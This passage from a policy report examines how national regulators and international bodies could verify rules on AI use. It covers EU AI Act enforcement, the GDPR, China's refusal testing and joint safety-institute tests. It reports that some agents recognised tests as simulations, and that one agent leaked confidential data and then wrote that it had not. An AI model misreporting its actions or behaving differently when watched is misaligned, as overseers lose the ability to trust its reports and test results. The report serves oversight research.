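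*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Britain wants a single set of global standards for safe AI development and plans to pursue it when it leads the G20 in 2027. Company leaders asked the Council for something closer to verification. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what the most advanced models can do. The ban he proposed is a use obligation. Governments could probably agree on its text quickly, but it would be harder to find out whether each country's companies obeyed it.

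Despite its objection to global governance, the United States made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents that autumn. Incident reporting is a sensible place to begin. When an AI system causes harm abroad, the victim has its own evidence, which another government can compare with what the developer's regulator reports. This form of paired reporting would work only for incidents that the victim noticed.

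At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026) reports that he did not think one model would suit every country, and that he wanted states to become better at testing whether AI systems work safely in local conditions.

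The certification plan of Trager and colleagues comes closest to this outline, since it combines common minimum standards with national regulators and help for those that need it. But a year is a short time for negotiations that the United States opposes, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Trager and colleagues suggested that a small group of countries could start without waiting for everyone. If the United States stayed out, the members would have to decide whether to restrict trade with it or make an exception for it, even though its regulation matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

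## National oversight of AI use in practice, 2024 to 2026

An international agreement on the use of AI would have to start from the regulators that countries already have, and the European Union has done the most to create them. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, leaves most enforcement of its rules on AI use to the 27 member states, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors whether they do it. The Commission can take a member state to court, which neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can do, so the Act tests national enforcement under outside supervision in unusually good conditions.

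### Who enforces the EU's AI Act

The Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, are legal if the system meets certain standards. General-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, have separate rules.

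In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) calls the enforcement model a hybrid. National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, and the Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

Each state must have at least two authorities. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, a market surveillance authority can obtain a company's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, and anyone may complain to it.

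A state with several market surveillance authorities must make one of them its single point of contact. The German government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, its network regulator, whose *Single Point of Contact* describes this office as the only channel to the Commission and to the other states' contacts. The office resembles a National Authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that it may be the contact for a dozen other regulators. *The AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the law, counts 88 responsibilities at national level.

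### The deadline of August 2025

States had until 2 August 2025 to designate these authorities and notify the Commission, but most did not do so in time. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study from October 2025, found that the majority were behind schedule a week before the deadline and many had announced nothing. A few days after the deadline, a Commission official told Euronews (2025) that some notifications had arrived.

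The AI Office had expected some states to be late in choosing their national authorities. On 28 July it asked states to nominate members for the working groups of the European AI Board, where national officials meet. Gross (2025), in *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*, advised states that had not yet chosen their authorities to nominate people provisionally from the ones they expected to choose. This kept the meetings going, but some officials were helping to coordinate enforcement before they had enforcement powers.

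Progress since then has been slow. The Future of Life Institute recorded this position on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline:

| Position | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One designated, or plans announced (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
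| Neither designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

France and Germany, the two largest economies in the EU, were still waiting for their parliaments to act. Every state had met a separate duty to name the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and equality commissions. Belgium, which had no market surveillance authority, listed 20 such bodies. That duty was probably easier to meet because the bodies already existed and governments only had to list them.

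Even finding out which states have an authority is difficult. In spring 2026 the Commission's public list gave a single point of contact for only eight of the 27 states, and marked three of those as awaiting a final national decision. It gave none for Finland, Hungary or Denmark, even though Denmark's law had taken effect on the day of the deadline. It listed Latvia's contact as settled, but the Future of Life Institute knew only of a report recommending one. The Commission was still considering some notifications, which may explain the gaps. The OPCW and the 1540 Committee have the same trouble keeping track of national laws, but they cover more than 190 countries with far fewer resources than the Commission.

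### Independence, staff and money

The Act lets each state design its own system. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications. Euronews (2025) reported in September that Ireland had spread market surveillance over 15 existing bodies, and that its government said this made it one of the few member states fully ready to enforce the rules. A single office is easier for outsiders to deal with, while 15 offices know their own industries better but some may be much more lenient with companies than others.

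Whatever the design, the authorities must be independent and impartial. Hungary made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority. The minister may still enforce the law fairly, but has a conflict of interest because the job is also to help businesses grow. To avoid the same kind of conflict, nuclear safeguards include checks on whether plant operators are independent of the people who keep the national accounts of nuclear material.

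Under Article 70, authorities must also have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. States must review these needs every year. They must also report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff by 2 August 2025 and every two years after that, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A state that had no authority in August 2025 would have had little to report about its staff, and the next report is not due until August 2027.

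Such reports are useful but measure only capacity. Two other reporting duties in the Act come closer to measuring enforcement. Market surveillance authorities must tell the Commission each year which banned practices they found and what they did about them, and states must report the fines they imposed. The 1540 matrix has no field for either. If a state reports no fines, the Commission can compare it with a neighbouring state where the same apps are sold.

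### What the Commission can do about a weak regulator

The European AI Board has one representative from each member state. According to Marcelin, the Board advises and coordinates, so it can recommend that a national authority take a case more seriously but cannot require it to.

If a national authority restricts an AI system, the Act lets other states and the Commission contest the restriction, and the Commission then decides whether it was justified. There is no matching procedure for cases where an authority should have restricted a system but did not, so a company has little reason to worry about a review if its own regulator is too lenient.

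If a state fails to act, the Commission can open infringement proceedings, its general remedy against states that break EU law. It sends the government a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and finally takes the case to the Court of Justice, which can eventually impose a fine. The Commission has said that it "may" open proceedings against states that failed to designate an authority.

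The Commission has used this procedure in very similar circumstances. Agence Europe reports that it sent formal notices to 18 states for failing to appoint anyone to run the Data Governance Act, an EU law on data sharing that had applied since September 2023. Of the 18 states that had not fully designated their AI authorities by June 2026, 14 had received one of those notices. Chance alone would produce about 12, since two thirds of all member states received one, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the same states are habitually late. Missing such deadlines seems to be normal in the EU, and the earlier notices did not change that.

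Proceedings also work much better against a country that has no regulator than against one whose regulator is too lenient. The Commission can prove that Austria has not appointed an authority by pointing to the lack of a decree. Proving that an existing authority was too lenient with a particular company would take several years and require the case file and an argument about what a reasonable regulator would have done.

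### How the delay changed the rules

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. For listed uses such as recruitment and education, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

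The amendment gives two main reasons, the late arrival of technical standards and the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". Many governments did not set up the regulators they were supposed to, and the companies that those regulators would have supervised received another 12 to 16 months. The decision was reasonable, because a company can't easily comply with rules when nobody has published the standards or can answer questions about them. But it means that a government that disliked the rules could help to postpone them by being slow, whereas a state that files its nuclear accounts late does not postpone safeguards for everyone else.

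The amendment also moved some oversight from member states to the AI Office, which is now solely responsible for AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The office therefore usually oversees a chatbot from a company that trains its own models, while the national authority oversees a recruitment tool that a small firm has built on someone else's model. Exceptions to the office's role include AI for courts, police, border control and critical infrastructure, which governments preferred to oversee themselves.

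Central supervision should also need fewer staff. In a document held by the Council of the European Union, the Commission estimated that it would need 53 more full-time staff for the new role, 15 of them transferred from other work. Leaving the task to member states would take 117 people, or about four per country. A team of four would struggle to examine even one leading AI system.

The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. If the company resists, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. These powers are stronger than an IAEA inspector's, though the office, like the IAEA, has limited staff. Stan reported in July 2026, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. The AI Office and the national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August, according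 to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

National authorities gained one useful right in return. If they suspect that a company supervised by the AI Office is breaking the rules, they can ask the Office to act, and within four months it must either agree to do so or explain why not. Even a smaller country can therefore make the central regulator justify inaction. An international agreement could usefully copy this with the roles reversed, so that the central body could ask a national authority to act and the authority would have to agree or give its reasons.

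### The ban on nudification apps

The same amendment added the ninth banned practice, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude or sexual image without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

The ban bars companies from selling or launching a system meant to produce such material. It also bars them from offering a general image generator that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if users can predictably and repeatedly get such images from it without much technical work. Users break the law only if they use a system for this purpose, so a photographer who uses a badly protected image editor for innocent purposes does not break it.

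The amendment suggests safeguards such as removing such images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. For nude and sexual images made without consent, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. It excludes cartoons, medical uses and images the person freely agreed to. These limits on the ban do not apply to child sexual abuse material.

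An app that advertises itself as a way to undress strangers is easy for any regulator to judge. General image generators are harder because regulators have to decide how often the safeguards can fail and still be adequate. Anyone can test those safeguards without the maker's help, but two national authorities could still reach different conclusions about the same generator.

Responsibility for enforcing the ban is also divided. The AI Office handles image generators that belong to a large social network or whose maker also trained the model. National authorities handle small developers who build an app on someone else's model, and most users who break the law. Many nudification apps are likely to come from small developers, so national authorities will have to do much of the work. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher,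 but each state needs an authority to impose them. Less than six months before the ban took effect, six states had not chosen one.

### The longer record of data protection

The EU had already used this division of labour for its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data and has applied since 25 May 2018. National authorities enforce it. Marcelin points out that, unlike the AI Act, the GDPR requires data protection authorities to cooperate through a "one-stop shop" in cross-border cases.

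Under this procedure, the regulator of the country where a company has its main European office leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the heads of the national authorities, settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority. The lead regulator must follow the Board's decision.

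Many of the largest technology companies, including Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead regulator for much of the industry. Ireland's economy and tax revenue also depend heavily on these firms. *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (Irish Council for Civil Liberties, 2021) reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The commission objected that such counts ignored complaints it had settled without a formal decision.

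Enforcement can take years. On the day the GDPR took effect, the privacy group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish regulator announced its final decision in January 2023, more than four and a half years later.

The fines, however, have been large. The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2025) counted €5.88 billion in fines across Europe since 2018, of which Ireland had imposed about €3.5 billion. Ireland's total overstates how strict its regulator is, because it includes decisions that the Board forced on it. In December 2020 the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and after the Board intervened in 2021 the fine was €225 million. In July 2022 it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States, but the Board insisted on one. In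 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine yet under the GDPR.

These two cases are among the best evidence on how to detect a lenient regulator. Ireland's authority was competent, kept its files in order, and had investigated both companies at length. A body that certified regulators on their laws and staff would have passed it. The leniency came to light because other regulators read its draft decisions and reasoning, had the expertise to disagree, and could outvote the Irish authority.

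The procedure is much weaker against delay, because the other authorities cannot object until the lead regulator produces a draft. They can, however, take emergency measures in their own territory for up to three months. Norway's regulator, which takes part in the system although Norway is outside the EU, used this power against Meta's personalised advertising in July 2023, and that October the Board extended the ban across the European Economic Area. The Board can also tell a lead regulator to widen an investigation. Ireland challenged that power, but the EU's General Court rejected the challenge in January 2025.

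In 2025 the EU also agreed on deadlines for cross-border cases, normally 15 months with a possible extension of 12. It needed seven years of experience to agree on them, and they do not apply until 2027.

The AI Act has copied little of this. Its Board cannot overrule a national authority, and national authorities do not vote on each other's draft decisions. The Act instead avoids the worst of the Irish problem by having the AI Office supervise companies that build their own models. Any other company with a lenient national regulator has less to fear under the AI Act than under the GDPR.

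### The Council of Europe's convention

The EU can impose these arrangements because its members have accepted a common court and a common executive. A treaty open to other countries has neither. The nearest existing example is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign.

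Parties to the convention must set up or name at least one "effective mechanism" to oversee compliance at home. This mechanism must be independent and impartial, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can discuss these reports, make recommendations and help settle disagreements. The conference has no inspectors, and the convention does not provide for anyone to test an AI system.

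The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", and it must state its choice. Negotiators added this option largely because the United States and some other countries would not accept binding duties for private firms. Private firms build nearly all the leading AI systems, so the convention's effect depends heavily on what each government considers appropriate.

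Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems. Each exception has a reasonable explanation, but an overseer would have to trust a government's account of which systems are exempt. In nuclear safeguards, by contrast, a state must make an arrangement with the IAEA even to exempt fuel for military submarines.

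Signing the convention does not yet bind a country to it. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A year after it opened for signature, it still lacked the required ratifications. Countries would have up to two years after entry into force to submit their first reports, so the conference will have little to review for some time. The reports will resemble those that states send to the 1540 Committee, in which governments describe their own laws.

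### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety and no federal AI regulator. Several states have passed their own laws, which focus on the companies that build the most advanced models and leave most questions about everyday use to other legislation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the safety frameworks they follow and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general brings any court case. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

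Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal whether a company follows its own published framework, which a regulator can't learn by reading the framework, but it won't show whether the framework is adequate.

Companies will soon report the same incident to more than one state, and officials could compare the reports. This is a weaker check than comparing a nuclear exporter's report with the importer's, because the reports on an incident all come from the same company. It would catch carelessness, or a company that told one state less than another.

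In the United States, the main federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The name refers to AI in general, because an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

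Awkwardly, the auditors will start work a month before anyone has settled the standards. The companies also hire the auditors themselves. This is true of financial auditing too, which is still valuable, but there a federal regulator inspects the audit firms and false accounts carry legal penalties. A company that broke its promise under the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps White House disapproval.

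No American authority could currently answer to an international body for the whole country. California can report on its own oversight, but states do not make treaties, and the federal government has no comparable law to enforce and report on. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has good technical staff and tests models by agreement with their developers. It could serve as a point of contact, but it cannot license or fine anyone.

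The gap results from policy, and Congress could close it. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing law in 1998, the State Department houses the National Authority, and the Commerce Department collects declarations from companies. The American constitution allows a similar arrangement for AI, but the government's current hostility to international oversight prevents one.

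### China

China comes closer to having a single authority. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also controls what people may publish online, leads regulation of AI services. The CAC and six other agencies issued interim rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023.

Before a company can offer the Chinese public an AI service capable of influencing opinion, it must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC's provincial office examines the application before passing it to the national office. Companies also file details of their algorithms. The CAC publishes the names of registered services. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered, 238 of them that year.

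The assessment includes tests of what a model refuses to do. Under a February 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, companies were to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and to show that it refused at least 95% of a sample. A second bank contained questions the model should answer. The model could refuse no more than 5% of those, so a company could not pass by making its model refuse everything. Few other governments have defined an obligation on AI use in such measurable terms.

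Many of the forbidden answers are political. The rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and the risks listed in the standard include undermining the state as well as discrimination and violations of privacy. An international body interested in biological weapons would have to separate the tests on that subject from the censorship, and other governments would be reluctant to endorse the rest.

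The CAC could supply an international body with a register, test results and a record of rejected applications, if the government told it to. It has the staff and the legal power, and companies take it seriously. But it is also an office of the Communist Party, so it has no independence from the government whose conduct an international body might want to question. If the government decided to favour a company, the CAC would carry out the decision.

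Under the 2023 rules, a service sold only abroad also does not need to register, a gap that matters more to foreigners than to Chinese users. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to that public.

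## Two rules on AI use put to the test

How much an outside body can learn about a national AI regulator depends heavily on which rule the regulator enforces. Rule A prohibits public AI services from making sexual images of real people without their consent, much like the EU's ban on nudification apps. Rule B prohibits employers and police from using AI to infer people's emotions or to score citizens. The AI Act already bans social scoring and workplace emotion recognition, and Rule B extends the ban on emotion recognition to the police.

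The studies cited below tested other uses of AI or analysed verification in general. Applying their findings to Rules A and B is therefore inference, and the worked figures are illustrations.

Reading a country's laws works equally well as a check on both rules, with the same limits as the 1540 matrix. An outside body can learn a little more from declarations. Under Rule A, it could ask why a country with hundreds of AI companies reported no tests. But if a regulator reports that it visited 500 workplaces under Rule B and found no emotion recognition, the outside body cannot tell whether the inspectors looked in the right places.

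### Testing a public service

An outside body can check Rule A without help from the company or its government. It opens an ordinary account, uploads photographs of volunteers, and asks for sexual images of them without mentioning that they have agreed. Any image it receives harms nobody, but shows that the service would make sexual images of people who have not agreed.

Suppose the service produces a forbidden image in a proportion p of such requests. If the tests are independent, the probability that n of them all miss the problem is

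(1 − p)^n

To be 95% confident of seeing at least one violation, the tester needs the probability of seeing none to be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

| Violation rate | Tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The IAEA samples containers by similar reasoning, but it has to start from a list of them. Someone testing a public service can sample without one because anyone can make another request.

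If testers find no violations, they can put an upper bound on the violation rate, but they cannot conclude that violations never happen. If users make 100,000 such requests a month, a service that has passed 299 tests could still produce almost 1,000 forbidden images in that time. The rule therefore has to set an acceptable rate. If it allows 1%, a single violation does not prove a breach, and testers who find exactly one would need 473 tests in all to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit.

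The formula also assumes that the tests resemble users' real requests. Three hundred small variations on one sentence provide far less evidence than 300 distinct tests, and a tester who works in one language may miss failures in another. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small Meta model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. By the formula, the English result alone would justify 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe answers was below 4%, but in Swahili and Bengali it was 10.7%. The gap is large, though the exact rates are uncertain because another AI model labelled the answers and nobody checked its labels.

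A company could also try to recognise the testers by their payment cards, internet addresses or habits, and give them a stricter service. Testers can make this harder by buying access at irregular times through ordinary customers' accounts. The testers would need legal protection, because researchers who probe AI models risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*).

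A company could also get around the tests by selling a strict version in countries that test and a looser one elsewhere. The outside body would then have to buy access in each country, in the local language, and repeat the tests there.

Models that people download and run privately are a much bigger gap. Testers have no service to buy, and Rule A does not apply, although the victim of an image suffers the same harm. Strict enforcement against public services might push some users towards downloads. But an app that sells access to a downloaded model is still a public service, so testers can treat it like any other once they find it. They would have to search app stores and advertisements, because no register is likely to include every such app.

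### What AI safety institutes have tested together

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models, and these institutes have some experience working together. Their network has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

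*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two models in ten languages, led by Singapore's institute in February 2025. The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model out of its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and institutes with native speakers judged the answers. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10% to 15% of the English results. In Cantonese, Kiswahili and some other languages, a model might begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions. A regulator that counted every warning as a refusal would overstate how well models complied with its rules.

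The network's next exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. To pass, an agent might have to refuse a criminal request, ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or ask the user for a missing detail.

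Depending on the language, one model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the other passed 14% to 35%. The failures overstate the danger, because they include harmless tasks that an agent bungled. The results come from a single run in each language, and two percentage points amount to about three tasks.

Two more AI models graded the same work as the human judges. They disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. This matters for Rule A because a large testing programme would probably use automatic graders. If a grader missed 40% of forbidden images, a true violation rate of 1% would appear as 0.6%, and the tester would need 498 tests instead of 299.

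The agents also sometimes described the test as a simulation. In English, this happened at least twice with one model and five times with the other. One agent invented a false identity for a social security application and called the task an exercise. An AI system that recognizes a test may therefore behave either better or worse than usual, so testers cannot assume that their results make the company's system look better than it is.

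In 2026 the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested how well two authorities could reproduce each other's results. They agreed on the same three AI models and 12 routine tasks, such as handling a refund without disclosing confidential data. Each institute then built its own test system and ran every task ten times with each model. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scores differed despite efforts to align the two systems. On the six tasks that Singapore had designed, one model was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs in Singapore and 35% in Korea. An inspector who did not know that the model was the same might have taken the gap as proof that Koreans were getting a looser version. Authorities that want to compare countries should therefore use identical test software, or first learn how much their own systems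 normally differ.

An institute that takes part in a joint test may not be able to run one. Adan and colleagues examined the two exercises of 2025 and a pilot in November 2024, and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent tests, and Canada analysed results in Cantonese and Farsi, but no published record shows that either ran a model. The records also don't show whether they chose this role. By contrast, the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests on agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). If only a few wealthy governments could run the tests for an international agreement, the others would have to trust their results.

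The network's shared methods are also poorly suited to Rule A so far. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), the network's first guide to good practice, mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, including whether a model refuses harmful requests, but says the network may cover such areas later.

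### A rule that leaves no trace outside

Rule B is much harder to test because customers and website visitors cannot see the forbidden use. An employer might use software to rate call-centre workers' moods from their voices, and only the managers would see the ratings. A tester can buy the software and confirm that it infers emotions, but the same product may have lawful customers in medicine or market research.

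In a similar example from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a security consultant and a criminal ask a model to find the same weakness in a computer system and receive the same answer. Only the context makes one request legal and the other illegal, and that context may not appear in the model's data.

The best evidence of a breach of Rule B is in the user's own records, such as contracts, camera settings and personnel files. If the user is a police force, the state holds the evidence and also employs the regulator who is supposed to ask for it.

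Inspectors could still learn from a visit by looking at screens, reading invoices and interviewing workers in private. But a manager can switch off a program in seconds, and software leaves nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors can wipe off the walls of an enrichment plant. There are also far more workplaces than nuclear plants, so most employers would never see an international inspector. National labour inspectors could visit many more workplaces, but they work for the state whose enforcement is being checked.

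### Substitutes for a countable quantity

AI use has no equivalent of the material balance at a nuclear plant. A model can answer another million requests without using up anything an inspector could weigh, so the outside body needs other records to compare.

**Logs of use.** An operator can record each exchange with a model and let inspectors check some of the records. To stop the operator from altering them, Harack and colleagues suggest that it first send the inspector a cryptographic commitment for each record, a short string of characters that fixes the content without revealing it. After receiving the commitments, the inspector chooses at random which records to open.

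If 1% of the logged exchanges break the rule, opening 299 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the log has 100,000 entries or 100 million. If only one exchange in a log of a million breaks the rule, the inspector would have to open 950,000 for the same chance of finding it. Sampling logs therefore suits a rule about frequent abuse, such as Rule A, much better than a ban on helping to make biological weapons, where one successful request could be disastrous.

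The log must also record what the system did, since the system's own account may be false. In one test that Baek and colleagues describe, an agent told a customer about confidential risk warnings on the customer's file, then wrote that it had not revealed them.

A law could require every employer and police force to register the AI systems it uses on people. The register would resemble a list of nuclear sites and could just as easily be incomplete. Its main advantage is that inspectors who find an unregistered system can prove a breach without first proving what the system was doing.

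Complaints and incident reports can point to systems missing from the register, but they are a poor measure of how common violations are. A publicity campaign may double the number of complaints while abuse is falling. Workers cannot complain about software they do not know about, and citizens may be afraid to complain about the police.

**Paired reports from suppliers and users.** A cloud company could report which customers rent emotion-recognition tools, and the customers could report which tools they use. A police force that appeared only in the supplier's report would have to explain why it hadn't reported its use. As with nuclear shipments, the comparison is most convincing when the two parties are in different countries. The method fails if the police run their own software on their own computers.

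**Attestation of the running model.** Some leading AI chips can already produce a signed statement about the code and data loaded on them. The inspector first tests a model and records its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's contents. The chip later calculates the fingerprint of whatever is running and signs it with a secret key. If the two fingerprints match, the chip is running the tested model. Harack and colleagues also describe a ledger that would prove which models had been loaded into a machine's memory.

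For Rule A, attestation could show that a company runs the same model in every country. The fingerprint would also have to cover the filters and hidden instructions around the model, because a company could keep the model and remove the filters. Attestation would be less useful for Rule B. It could prove that no specialised emotion-recognition model had run on a machine, but many general-purpose models can also describe the mood of a face when asked.

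### What computers could prove to another state

Harack and colleagues rate how well states could verify several kinds of agreement. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small data centres, algorithms improve rapidly, and treaties may have to cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies.

| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
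|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The fourth row matters most for rules on use because it covers running models as well as training them. Its "yes" depends on a good deal of construction. States would inspect and monitor one another's data centres, and the hardware would commit to the data passing through it. The parties would also jointly build a neutral data centre that would check the secret data against the rules and release only the result, so that neither side saw the other's secrets.

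Even so, Harack and colleagues consider AI use harder to regulate than AI development. They cite the variety of equipment and the threat to privacy, and they point out that most existing methods of proving that a model produced a particular answer take many times longer than producing the answer.

According to the study, such a system could check rules such as limits on what users may request and what a model may produce. Rule A fits that description if the service runs in a monitored data centre. Rule B fits only partly. The system could restrict sensitive requests to certain users, but it would need a reliable way to identify users, a problem the study leaves aside. Emotion-recognition software may also run on an office computer or a police camera, outside any monitored data centre.

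Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which outsiders examine the activity itself, from indirect verification through a domestic regulator. They expect inspecting states to prefer direct verification and inspected states to prefer indirect verification. They do not take a side, but they analyse only direct verification from then on. Their "yes" for data centres therefore does not extend to an international body that supervises a national regulator and sees only its reports.

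### Incapable, lenient and dishonest governments

A government that cannot enforce Rule A would lose little by allowing outside tests. An international laboratory could test the services on sale in the country and give a small authority evidence it could not gather itself. Rule B requires more local work, because someone has to visit workplaces and read contracts. Training existing labour inspectors would probably be cheaper than creating a separate AI inspectorate.

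Tests are especially useful when a capable regulator protects a favoured company. Suppose an outside body obtains forbidden images in 15 of 300 attempts, sends the results to the national authority, and repeats the test four months later. If it then obtains 14, the authority has either done nothing or failed to make the company obey. The repeated test measures the effect of enforcement, which the IAEA does not try to measure when it assesses a state system. It would not show why enforcement failed, but it would give other governments a specific question to ask.

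No such measurement exists for Rule B. If the regulator ignores a large employer, workers' complaints and a foreign supplier's sales records may expose the employer, but they are weak evidence of why the regulator did not act. Other regulators could better judge its reasons by reading its draft decisions, as they do under the GDPR, although this would not help if the regulator never opened a case.

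The two rules differ most when the state is the offender. A government has little reason to run a public service that makes sexual images. Its intelligence agency might make such images of an opposition politician, but it would do so privately, where neither Rule A nor the tests apply. But Rule B directly restricts the police, so the national regulator would be the official source of answers about its own government's conduct, much as Syria's old National Authority was.

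A foreign supplier's records might contradict those answers. If the police had written the software themselves, outsiders would depend on whistleblowers or leaked documents. Outsiders could ask to visit, but a refusal would be weaker evidence of a violation than it is at a plutonium store, because many honest governments would also refuse to open police files to foreigners.

### Objections to borrowing from nuclear safeguards

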